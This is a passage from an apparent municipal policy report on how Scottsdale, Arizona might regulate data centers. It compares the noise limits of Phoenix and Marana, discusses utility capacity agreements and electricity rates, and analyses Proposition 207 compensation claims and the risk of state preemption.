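The draft required an independent acoustical engineer to measure the existing noise, including at the nearest residential property line. The developer's noise-reduction methods would become a condition of final site plan approval, and the city would withhold the final certificate of occupancy, the document that lets a building open, if the data center was too loud. The adopted version probably kept these requirements, because AZBEX did not list them among the significant changes. It may also have kept the 300-foot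 trigger, in which case a data center 400 feet from homes might not be subject to the decibel limits unless its permit added them.

The draft did not require testing after the building opened, so Phoenix would have to rely on ordinary code enforcement and the permit's conditions. That would probably mean waiting for a neighbor to complain.

In a November 2025 case, the owners of a 42.6-acre business park beside Interstate 17, with apartments on its western side, proposed a limit of 70 dBA at all hours and an exemption for backup generators. At night, that would have allowed more than 300 times the sound energy of the city's 45 dBA limit. City staff recommended the standard limits of 55 dBA by day and 45 dBA at night, but accepted that a noise study might justify adjusting them because of the freeway and nearby industry.

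### Marana's October 2026 revision

The Town of Marana's *Marana Ordinance No. 2024.029* (2024) already limited noise to 55 dBA at residential and mixed-use property, day and night, with higher limits beside farms, shops and industry. After residents repeatedly brought up noise at hearings on two large data center plans, the town hired an acoustical consultant to review the ordinance, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana planners back new data center noise and shutdown rules* (2026).

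On October 20, 2026, Marana's council voted 5-1 to lower the night noise limit beside homes to 50 dBA and add separate dBC limits for low-frequency noise, according to Tucson Daily Brief's *Marana tightens data center noise rules and adds decommissioning bonds* (2026). The revision also adds a 5-decibel penalty for an audible tone, so a transformer hum measured at 48 dBA counts as 53 dBA and exceeds the night limit.

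| | Phoenix (2025) | Marana (revised 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Day limit near homes | 55 dBA | 55 dBA |
| Night limit near homes | 45 dBA | 50 dBA |
| Night hours on weekdays | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. | 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Where measured | Nearest residentially zoned property line | Affected property's line |
| Low-frequency limit | None in the general standard | Separate dBC limits |
| Regular tests after opening | None in the draft | Yearly for five years, then on request |

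Phoenix is stricter in the middle of the night, but on weekday evenings between 7 and 10, Marana's limit is 5 decibels lower.

Developers in Marana must now measure existing noise for 24 hours and use the quietest hourly average as the baseline, so they cannot choose the loudest part of the day. If existing noise is above the town's limit, that level becomes the maximum for the site. Chandler relies more heavily on a baseline. A data center there may not be louder than the level an engineer recorded before construction, according to the city's *Chandler's Data Center Ordinance Now in Effect*. A baseline protects a quiet neighborhood well, but near a freeway or an airport it could allow much more noise than a fixed limit would.

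Before a data center opens in Marana, an independent engineer must measure its noise at peak operation. If the data center fails the test, the town will not issue a permanent certificate of occupancy, but it can issue a 30-day temporary certificate and extend it. The operator could then run the building for some time while trying to reduce the noise. The yearly studies begin after the town issues the permanent certificate.

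A later violation can lead to citations, with each day counted separately, and to action against the operator's business license. The town can also ask a court for an injunction, and ignoring a court order to stop the noise can lead to criminal charges. Council member Patrick Cavanaugh, who voted no, doubted that these penalties were enough, because operators might treat fines as a cost of doing business. His worry is reasonable, since a data center drawing a constant 200 MW would use about $336,000 of electricity a day at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A fine of a few thousand dollars would hardly matter to its operator, but losing the business license would.

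Residents also questioned who measures the noise. The developer chooses and pays the engineer who monitors it, an arrangement Vice Mayor Roxanne Ziegler criticized in Tucson Spotlight's *Marana approves rezoning for massive data center project*. She wanted the town to have the final say, or at least to agree on the choice. Scottsdale could avoid the problem by hiring the engineer itself and billing the operator.

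Others thought 50 dBA was still too loud. Council member-elect Jackie McGuire cited a World Health Organization finding that night noise above 40 decibels harms health, and another speaker wanted the limit set at 50 dBA or 5 decibels above the existing noise, whichever was lower. The planning commission recommended the staff version. The two large plans approved in January 2026 will keep the old 55 dBA night limit because they include the earlier noise table.

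### Scottsdale's existing noise rules

Scottsdale has a general noise ordinance but no noise standard specific to data centers. *Data Center Handout* appears to list "no special considerations" for noise or backup power in the cities without a data center ordinance, including Scottsdale.

Scottsdale's biggest difference from Phoenix and Marana is therefore when its noise rules apply. A general noise ordinance lets a city act after neighbors are disturbed, when the fans and chillers are already installed and expensive to replace. It does not normally require a developer to predict the noise before construction or prove that a finished building is quiet enough before it opens. On industrial land, where Scottsdale's code appears to allow data centers by right, the council would also have no permit to attach noise conditions to.

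The city attorney would need to check how the existing ordinance treats continuous noise, where officers take readings, and whether low-frequency sound counts. If those terms are adequate, a new rule could refer to them and add only the studies. Tucson's *Proposed Large-Scale Data Center Regulations* would similarly require large data centers to comply with the city's existing section on excessive noise.

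Much of Scottsdale's industrial land is around its airport, where aircraft raise the daytime noise level. A baseline measured there in the afternoon would allow a developer to make more noise. Marana's quietest-hour method would come closer to what residents hear at night.

### Who controls Scottsdale's electricity

Two utilities serve Scottsdale, and a property's address determines which one supplies it. Arizona Public Service (APS) is an investor-owned utility whose rates are set by the Arizona Corporation Commission, a five-member body elected statewide. The Salt River Project (SRP) is a public power district whose own elected board sets its prices. A commission decision on data center rates would therefore apply to APS customers in Scottsdale but not to SRP customers.

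Large power plants and high-voltage transmission lines in either territory need a state certificate, which the commission must approve, whichever utility builds them.

Scottsdale can regulate what happens on a data center's land, including where a substation goes, how the owner screens it, whether generators may run, and what evidence a developer must provide before the city approves a site plan. The city cannot set a data center's electricity rates or order a utility to build more generation.

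### Phoenix's utility letter

Many cities ask for proof that a utility can supply the site. Marana's 2024 ordinance requires a developer to name the intended source of power, estimate future needs and provide written confirmation from the utility that enough power exists.

Under Phoenix's draft, the city would not approve a preliminary site plan until a utility confirmed in a "will-serve" letter that it could meet the data center's demand within two years. In Rose Law Group's *Proposed zoning policy for Phoenix data centers needs ‘crucial tweaks’*, the developers' lawyer Jordan Rose objected especially to the two-year timeline. Nine of the 14 village planning committees that voted wanted another 60 to 90 days of work on the draft, and Rose Law Group Reporter listed "moratorium issues" with the letter among their reasons.

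The objection is that if a utility needs four years to build the lines and power plants for a new customer, it cannot honestly promise service in two. Every large project would then fail the requirement because of the utility's construction schedule, and the city would have stopped data centers without voting to do so.

The city had good reason to ask, however. A developer who cannot get enough grid power may run generators for years while waiting for it. Phoenix staff wrote that a data center producing its own power, permanently or temporarily, raises different health and safety questions, and that large-scale generation may not be compatible with nearby homes. Even a site with full utility service may need a new substation or transmission line.

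Phoenix kept the requirement but changed its terms. In June 2025, Gomes told the planning commission that staff had modified the policy after hearing concerns about the letter (*Data Centers General Plan Amendment*, 2025). The new wording calls for an "agreement" from the utility to ensure that the grid has enough capacity. The city probably dropped the two-year deadline from the zoning code too. When staff reviewed the business park beside Interstate 17 that fall, they asked for a contractual agreement affirming the utility's "capacity and commitment" to serve the project, and gave no deadline for delivering the power.

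A signed service agreement is an improvement for a developer facing a long wait for power, because it can provide for service in 2030. But it may be harder to get than a letter stating the utility's expectations, because it commits both sides, perhaps before the developer knows whether the city will approve the building. Scottsdale could ask for a preliminary letter with the application and the signed agreement before it issues a building permit.

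### Generators, substations and energy reports

A 200 MW data center could need 80 backup generators of 2.5 MW each. Running all 80 at once would be about 19 decibels louder than running one, if they were equally far from the listener, so testing rules greatly affect the noise. Marana allows tests only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and requires diesel generators to meet the strictest federal emissions tier. Under the 2026 revision, tests must also meet the ordinary noise limits.

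During a power failure, Marana's generators may exceed those limits, but only if the loss of power is "genuine and unforeseen." The revision excludes generators run to save money, to reduce demand at peak hours, or under a voluntary agreement to cut grid use. This protects neighbors but makes it harder for data centers to reduce their demand on the grid. On a hot August evening, a utility may want data centers to switch to their own power so that it has more for air conditioners. Under Marana's rule, they could do so only if they stayed within the noise limits, which would be easier with batteries.

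Aurora requires new or enlarged data centers to have either on-site renewable generation for at least 25 percent of their peak demand or storage that can carry at least half their load through a 15-minute disruption, the Daily Herald reported. For a 200 MW load, that means 50 MW of renewable generation or about 25 megawatt-hours of batteries. Solar panels with 50 MW of capacity would need several times the area of the 47-acre General Dynamics site. Aurora acts under Illinois law, so Scottsdale's attorney would have to determine whether an Arizona city could impose the same requirement.

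Substations are simpler to regulate. Marana requires screening around them and requires smaller power lines to be buried, but it exempts transmission lines of 48 kilovolts or more from the burial rule. A data center could comply and still bring tall transmission towers to the edge of a neighborhood.

Annual energy reports would let a city see whether a data center was using more electricity without expanding its building. According to De Leon, Oro Valley's staff proposed requiring the reports for five years and then on request, the planning commission made the requirement permanent, and the town council then chose a ban instead. The City of Tucson says it requires large data centers to disclose their energy mix, including renewables.

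A useful report would include peak demand as well as the yearly total. A data center that used 131,400 megawatt-hours in a year might have drawn a constant 15 MW, or 30 MW for half the year. Drawing 30 MW requires twice the electrical capacity and probably more cooling equipment. Reporting alone would not limit demand, so if Scottsdale approved a data center at 15 MW and wanted to keep it there, the permit would have to cap demand at that level.

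### Do data centers raise other customers' bills?

Data centers can raise other customers' electricity bills, but the public evidence in Arizona does not show by how much. The effect depends mostly on whether a data center pays the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve it.

Suppose that serving a data center costs a utility an extra $150 million a year. If the data center pays $170 million, the extra $20 million helps cover costs that all customers share, so their bills can fall slightly. If it pays $120 million, other customers have to cover the remaining $30 million. That is about $21 a year each if spread evenly over 1.4 million customers, roughly the number APS has. A bigger risk is that a utility builds for a data center that opens late or not at all, or uses less power than expected. Minimum monthly payments and a large deposit can move that risk back to the developer.

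Both sides have mainly offered assertions about whether data centers raise other customers' rates. SRP, which will sell the power to Menlo Digital's planned data center in Ahwatukee, predicted that the project would not increase other customers' rates, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Ahwatukee residents push back on proposed 38-acre Menlo Digital data center*. Attorney General Kris Mayes has blamed data centers for part of two utilities' rate requests, but such requests also cover replacing old equipment, buying fuel and serving new homes, so the data centers' share can't be determined from the size of an increase.

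The Corporation Commission opened a review of its data center policies in April 2025, and higher rates for data centers were one possibility, according to Axios' *Phoenix City Council to consider zoning policy for data centers*. In its 2025 rate case, APS asked for a much larger increase for its biggest round-the-clock users, including data centers, than for households. The commission decides how much of a utility's costs each group of customers pays, so it can change such a request before setting rates.

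The Project Blue power agreement, which the commission approved in December 2025, applies to a single customer of a utility that does not serve Scottsdale. Mayes objected to the agreement's secrecy. Outsiders cannot check whether a contract protects other customers if they cannot see its prices and minimum payments.

Scottsdale could ask a developer to disclose those terms, but it could not change them. The city can apply to take part in an APS rate case before the commission. For a data center in SRP's territory, the city would have to make its case to SRP's board.

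## Property-rights law and the case for acting before an application

Arizona voters passed Proposition 207, the Private Property Rights Protection Act, in 2006. It can require a city to compensate an owner when a new land-use law lowers a property's value, so a landowner might seek payment from Scottsdale over a new data center rule. The Goldwater Institute, a Phoenix think tank that litigates for property owners, helped draft the law, according to its *Foothills Amicus Brief* (2024). The Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026) describes the law as an obstacle to Arizona's efforts to restrict the industry.

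### What an owner must show

The main provision is the Arizona Legislature's *12-1134. Diminution in value; just compensation*. It entitles owners to compensation if a new city law reduces both an existing right to use, divide, sell or possess their land and the land's fair market value. They must have acquired the land before the city passed the law.

The need to show an existing right would limit claims in Scottsdale. The city's code appears to allow data centers by right only in its two industrial districts, so an owner of industrial land could argue that a ban took that right away. The owner of a house or an office building would have a much weaker case, because the code did not clearly allow a data center there before the ban.

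Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1136. Definitions*, the law covers any statute, rule, ordinance or resolution that regulates the use of land, not only bans. A permit requirement or a required half-mile distance from homes could therefore lead to a claim if it made the land less valuable.

Compensation equals the drop in fair market value on the date the city enacts the law. Fair market value is the most likely price the land would bring on the open market from a buyer who knows every use it is suited for. An industrial parcel's price can therefore include a premium for its potential as a data center site, even if the owner runs a warehouse there.

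An owner does not have to apply for a data center, or for an exception to the new rule, before seeking compensation.

### From the demand to a lawsuit

The owner first sends the city a written demand for a specific amount. The city then has 90 days to agree on a payment, amend or repeal the law, or give the owner a binding waiver, which is a promise not to enforce the law on that parcel. If the law still applies after 90 days, the owner can sue.

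A waiver stays with the land when the owner sells it. If a city waives a rule for a landowner with no plans to build, a data center company may later buy the site.

The owner must sue within three years of the date the law takes effect or the date it first reduces the rights attached to that parcel, whichever is later. Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-1135. Attorney fees and costs*, an owner may recover its legal fees if it wins and does not pay the city's if it loses, which makes even a doubtful claim cheaper to pursue.

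### A hypothetical claim

Suppose that Scottsdale bans large data centers on March 1, 2027, with immediate effect, and that a company has owned a 20-acre industrial parcel since 2015. The figures in this example are invented.

Before the ban, buyers would have paid $1.2 million an acre, or $24 million in total, partly because a data center could go there. Afterward, they would pay $900,000 an acre, or $18 million, for a warehouse site, a loss of $6 million.

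The company demands $10 million on June 1, 2027. The 90 days end on August 30. If the city has done nothing by then, the company can sue, and it would normally have until March 1, 2030 to do so. A court that accepted the figures above would award $6 million and might add legal fees.

The result depends heavily on the type of rule and the timing:

| Hypothetical situation | Value before | Value after | Loss |
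|---|---|---|---|
| The city bans data centers | $24 million | $18 million | $6 million |
| The city requires a permit, and buyers expect a 50 percent chance of getting one | $24 million | $21 million | $3 million |
| The city bans data centers after developers have bid the land up to $2 million an acre | $40 million | $18 million | $22 million |
| The owner bought the parcel after the ban | Not relevant | Not relevant | No claim of its own |

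The second row leaves out the cost and delay of applying for a permit, which would increase the loss. The third row shows the financial risk of waiting. The land and the ban are the same as in the first row, but the city faces a bill almost four times as large because developers have started competing for the site.

### The health and safety exemption

Proposition 207 exempts laws that restrict land use to protect public health and safety. The statute's examples include fire and building codes, sanitation, traffic control and pollution control. It also exempts limits on traditional public nuisances, rules that federal law requires, and laws that do not directly regulate an owner's land.

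Tucson's August 2025 motion gave public health and safety as the purpose of new data center zoning, and Phoenix announced its 2025 data center rules as a way to address health and safety concerns. Those statements help a city claim an exemption, but the city has to prove that the exemption applies. In a 2012 case over Sedona's ban on short-term rentals, the Arizona Court of Appeals held that a city must show that health and safety was its law's principal purpose.

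A night noise limit based on evidence about sleep or emissions standards for diesel generators would fit the exemption better than a ban meant to save land for employers with more jobs, because they have an obvious health purpose. Council members who defended a ban mainly on economic grounds could give a landowner's lawyer useful evidence.

A large water user ordinance may avoid the problem in another way. If it sets conditions for city water service and does not change the permitted uses of land, Scottsdale could argue that the ordinance does not directly regulate anyone's land. That argument would be weaker for a cooling requirement in the zoning code.

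### Tucson avoids a citywide ban

Tucson adopted strict zoning in August 2026 instead of a ban because it feared a conflict with Proposition 207, AZBEX reported. Residents had pressed for an outright ban.

That choice probably reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Land that might still be rezoned is usually worth more than land where data centers are illegal, so each owner's loss should be smaller. But the statute does not distinguish between a ban and a demanding approval process. Phoenix and Marana both face claims over rules that still allow data centers with the council's approval.

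Councilman Kevin Dahl's promise that Tucson's current council would reject every hyperscale project could also weaken the city's position. An owner might use it to argue that buyers see no realistic chance of a rezoning and that the rule has lowered the land's value as much as a ban would.

### Phoenix grants waivers

Phoenix's July 2025 rules require a special permit for data centers. By March 2026, 11 owners had demanded a total of nearly $753 million, according to AZBEX. The demands ranged from $10 million to $155.4 million, and any payments would come from the city's general fund. Most or all of the owners said data centers had been a permitted use on their land.

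The city has responded mainly with waivers. On January 21, 2026, after postponing the item three times, the council approved a waiver for the Sheely family, which had demanded $112.8 million. According to tldrgov's *City Council Formal Meeting* (2026), the motion waived the special permit but neither approved nor denied on-site power generation, which would still need its own review.

Aligned Data Centers had demanded $75 million. It planned to turn a vacant office park in north Phoenix into a data center campus, according to ABC15's *Phoenix negotiates with developers after data center zoning rules trigger claims*. The City of Phoenix's *City Council Formal Meeting Results* (2026) show that the council approved its waiver on March 25. Phoenix also granted a waiver to LKY Real Estate Fund IV, which had demanded $10 million. The three waivers cover about $198 million in demands, roughly a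 quarter of the total. The council took up more data center waivers on July 1, according to Govly's *Phoenix City Council Formal Meeting July 1, 2026* (2026).

LKY's experience gives a rough idea of what a waiver can be worth. KTAR's *Phoenix data center project moves ahead* (2026) reported that in September 2026, LKY Development sold a 5.43-acre data center site south of downtown for $14.7 million. This is probably the land in the $10 million claim. If so, and if the claimed loss was accurate, the site would have been worth about $4.7 million without the right to build a data center. The waiver stays with the land, so the buyer, GI Partners, would also benefit from it.

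Not every owner has settled. West Buckeye Rd LP sued Phoenix, alleging that the rules had cut the value of its 70 acres by more than $54 million, or about $770,000 an acre. The company also said meeting the new standards would cost it at least $9 million. According to its complaint, the city offered to negotiate in October 2025 and received more details in November, but had neither paid nor granted a waiver.

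The Goldwater Institute argues that Proposition 207 has protected owners with "none of the chaos opponents predicted." Phoenix's experience supports that view in one respect, since AZBEX reported no payments to any of the 11 owners. But the city has given up its new permit requirement on some of the sites where companies most wanted to build. More owners could file until the summer of 2028, when the three-year period for the 2025 rules ends.

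### Marana's $350 million dispute

TMR Investors is demanding $350 million from Marana over the town's 2024 data center rules. TMR is the majority owner and developer of Tortolita, a 1,780-acre planned area.

Cree describes this as a lawsuit, but *Marana considers agreement with developer over $350 million data center claim* (AZPM, 2026) and *Marana council ties 3-3 on letting a developer skip data center rezoning* (De Leon, 2026) both call it a claim. "Claim" is the safer word, since Proposition 207 requires a written demand before a lawsuit. De Leon dates the filing to July 30, 2026, so the 90-day waiting period ended on October 28, and TMR could have sued by the time the council discussed a settlement on December 1.

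Under the proposed settlement, TMR would drop the claim, and Marana would let it build a data center on up to 93.17 acres without the rezoning and public hearings that the town normally requires. Most of the town's standards for water, power, noise and design would still apply as terms of the agreement. TMR would pay $4 million for public projects and give about 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, but only if someone built a data center.

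A builder would have to bring its own water, possibly from a well on the property. The agreement would not cap pumping, but the operator would have to replace the water, transfer stored-water credits or pay a fee starting at $600 per acre-foot. Council member Patrick Cavanaugh worried about nearby residents with fragile wells, many of whom have lower incomes.

The council split 3-3, with one member not voting, and agreed to return to the subject on December 15. Members had just discussed an addition to the agreement that would make TMR follow any future changes to the town's data center rules. Without it, the terms for those 93 acres would be fixed unless both sides agreed to change them. Staff had not yet raised the addition with TMR.

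Council member Jackie McGuire called the claim weak, and the amount looks high. The area's plan allows 93.17 acres of industrial land. If the whole loss came from that land, it would be about $3.8 million an acre. EdgeCore paid about $1 million an acre for its site in Mesa, and the full price of LKY's land near downtown Phoenix was about $2.7 million an acre. Spread over all 1,780 acres, the claim is a more believable $197,000 an acre, but TMR would then have to show that the rules had reduced the value of land well beyond the industrial area.

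Even so, a town may prefer a settlement to a small chance of a very large judgment. TMR could get most of what it wants without proving that it lost $350 million.

### When a developer gains a protected right to build

Arizona courts generally protect a developer from a change in the rules if it has a building permit or similar final approval and has then spent substantial money or started construction in reliance on it. Filing an application, buying land and drawing up plans are not usually enough.

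A developer can get protection earlier if the city agrees. State law allows a city to approve a "protected development right plan," which keeps the existing rules in force for a project over a set number of years. A development agreement can do the same.

If Scottsdale passed a rule before a company applied, the rule would cover that company. The council might also be able to change the rules while an application was pending, as long as the developer had no protected right. The legal deadline for acting comes somewhat later than the application.

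In practice, the council would have little time, because a text amendment takes months and a developer could get a building permit on industrial land before it passes. Cities also tend to exempt projects at an earlier stage than the courts require, as Phoenix and Mesa did.

Menlo Digital's five-building campus in Ahwatukee shows how rules adopted after a project's preliminary approval can lead to a dispute. The project received preliminary approvals in 2024, and Phoenix officials say the July 2025 rules do not apply to it. In November 2026, residents filed an $11 million notice of claim against the city, according to Focal News' *Ahwatukee Residents File $11M Claim to Halt 1M-Square-Foot Data Center* (2026). Their attorney, Anthony Ramirez, says the preliminary site plan expired on May 6 and that the city approved the final plan later that month, after the new rules took effect.

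The residents want a judge to stop construction, and they plan to seek $1 million for lost property values and $10 million for nuisances. Phoenix faces claims from both landowners who say its rules went too far and neighbors who say it failed to apply them.

### How much acting early would help Scottsdale

Mayor Lisa Borowsky wanted to be ready before an application arrived. Proposition 207 also gives the city reasons to act early, though no council member is quoted as citing it.

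Early rules would probably cost the city less because compensation depends on the land's value on the date of enactment, so later bidding by data center companies would not raise it. A company that bought land after that date would have no claim of its own, although it might benefit from a demand the previous owner had already made. The three-year period for making claims would also start sooner.

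Councilman Adam Kwasman objected that data centers are not an issue in Scottsdale. If he is right, buyers are paying little or nothing extra for industrial land because of its data center potential, so restricting that use should cost the city very little. The restriction would cost more if he is wrong, but the city would also have more reason to want it.

Acting before an application does not prevent claims, however, because an owner can claim lost value without having proposed a project. Marana received its $350 million demand even though it acted before any application. General Dynamics, which owned the largest industrial site discussed in Scottsdale, could make a claim if a new rule reduced the site's value, whether or not anyone had planned a data center there.

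Scottsdale could prepare for property-rights claims by including a waiver process in its ordinance. Mesa's 2025 rules let some owners of land already zoned for employment uses request a binding waiver, according to the Compute Law Blog. This would be quicker than negotiating each claim individually, but it might encourage owners to request waivers. The city would still have to decide how many exceptions it could grant before the rule had little effect.

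### Waiting, pausing or negotiating

The simplest alternative is to wait, which requires no compensation and lets Scottsdale see how the Phoenix and Marana claims turn out. A court decision in the West Buckeye case could show whether a special permit counts as a compensable loss and whether the health and safety exemption covers it. But while the city waits, a by-right project on industrial land could move far enough to gain protection from later rules.

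A temporary moratorium would stop new approvals while the city studied data centers, but Arizona law makes one hard to justify. A city must publish notice at least 30 days before a public hearing and make written findings. It must generally show either that the moratorium is needed to prevent a shortage of water, sewer or street capacity, or a compelling need for other public facilities, such as police and fire stations. The moratorium expires within months unless the city extends it with new findings.

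Worries about noise would not meet that test, and an electricity shortage probably would not either. Water is the most plausible basis because Scottsdale is losing part of its Colorado River supply. But a finding about water would not easily support a pause on data centers with dry coolers, which use very little water.

A moratorium could also lead to Proposition 207 claims, since it restricts the use of land. Losses should be smaller than under a permanent ban because the restriction is short. Oro Valley's approach, a ban followed by a study, has no expiration date, but an owner could claim a longer loss of rights or argue that the ban is really a moratorium.

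The city has its strongest bargaining position when an owner needs a rezoning. Proposition 207 allows owners to waive claims over actions they requested, and cities often make this waiver a condition of approval. The City of Phoenix's *Formal Agenda* (2026) includes an example for 2.76 acres of commercial land, where the owner must sign the waiver and record it with the county before Phoenix approves a preliminary site plan.

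| Approach | Effect on a by-right project | Likely Proposition 207 risk | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt rules early | New rules apply unless the project is already protected | Moderate, depending on the rule | Owners have three years to bring claims |
| Wait | The project can go ahead under the old code | None until the city acts | The city may act too late |
| Temporary moratorium | Delays approval for months | Lower, because the loss is temporary | Hard to justify under state law |
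| Negotiate at rezoning | None | Low if the owner signs a waiver | Does not reach land where data centers are already allowed |

Negotiation alone would therefore not cover the industrial land where Scottsdale has the least control. Marana's proposed settlement is also a negotiation, but the landowner there is using a claim to get out of the rezoning process.

Early rules look most useful if they are narrow. A permit requirement, a night noise limit and a cooling standard would give Scottsdale more control over industrial sites, and each is easier to defend than a ban. The permit requirement would still carry some risk, given Phoenix's 11 claims.

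### State laws that could override the city's rules

Arizona cities get their zoning powers from the state, and the legislature can take some of those powers back. In July 2026, Scottsdale's lobbyist, Marc Osborn, told the council about attempts to do so.

Those bills covered land use in general, so a city could lose authority over data centers through a law written mainly for housing or building design. Scottsdale can reduce the risk by basing its rules on measurable effects such as noise and water use, but a state law that clearly overrides a local ordinance would still prevail.

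The November election may have made tighter state rules more likely. Priest (2026), in *Data center regulation could be first test of Arizona’s new Democratic trifecta*, wrote that opposition to data centers helped Arizona Democrats win, but that regulating them could cause early friction within the party. De Leon reported that Attorney General Kris Mayes wants a moratorium and also wants residents to be able to vote on data center proposals, which would require a new state law.

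A statewide moratorium could give Scottsdale time to write its rules without meeting the legal test for a city moratorium. It would also direct any compensation claims from owners to the state instead of the city, because Proposition 207 makes the government that enacted a law responsible for compensation.

The legislature cannot easily remove that risk by exempting data centers from Proposition 207. Under Arizona's Voter Protection Act, a 1998 ballot measure, it cannot repeal a law that voters approved. It can amend one only with a three-fourths vote in each chamber, and only if the change furthers the law's purpose. A bill that reduced owners' right to compensation would have trouble meeting the purpose requirement.

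### The position in Washington

President Trump's December 2025 executive order on state AI laws was more limited than the federal override that former Senator Kyrsten Sinema had predicted in Chandler. It called for a legislative proposal to override many of those laws but exempted state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

An executive order alone cannot cancel a city's zoning code, and Congress would have to pass a law to do what Sinema described. Arizona cities have continued to act as though they can regulate. Tucson, Oro Valley and Marana all adopted or tightened rules between August and October 2026, and in December Marana's council was still debating whether to waive its rezoning requirement.

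The exception for permitting reforms leaves some uncertainty. Without abolishing zoning, a federal law could set deadlines for local decisions or limit the grounds for refusing a project. Clear written standards would probably hold up better under such a law than a council's broad discretion to refuse projects.
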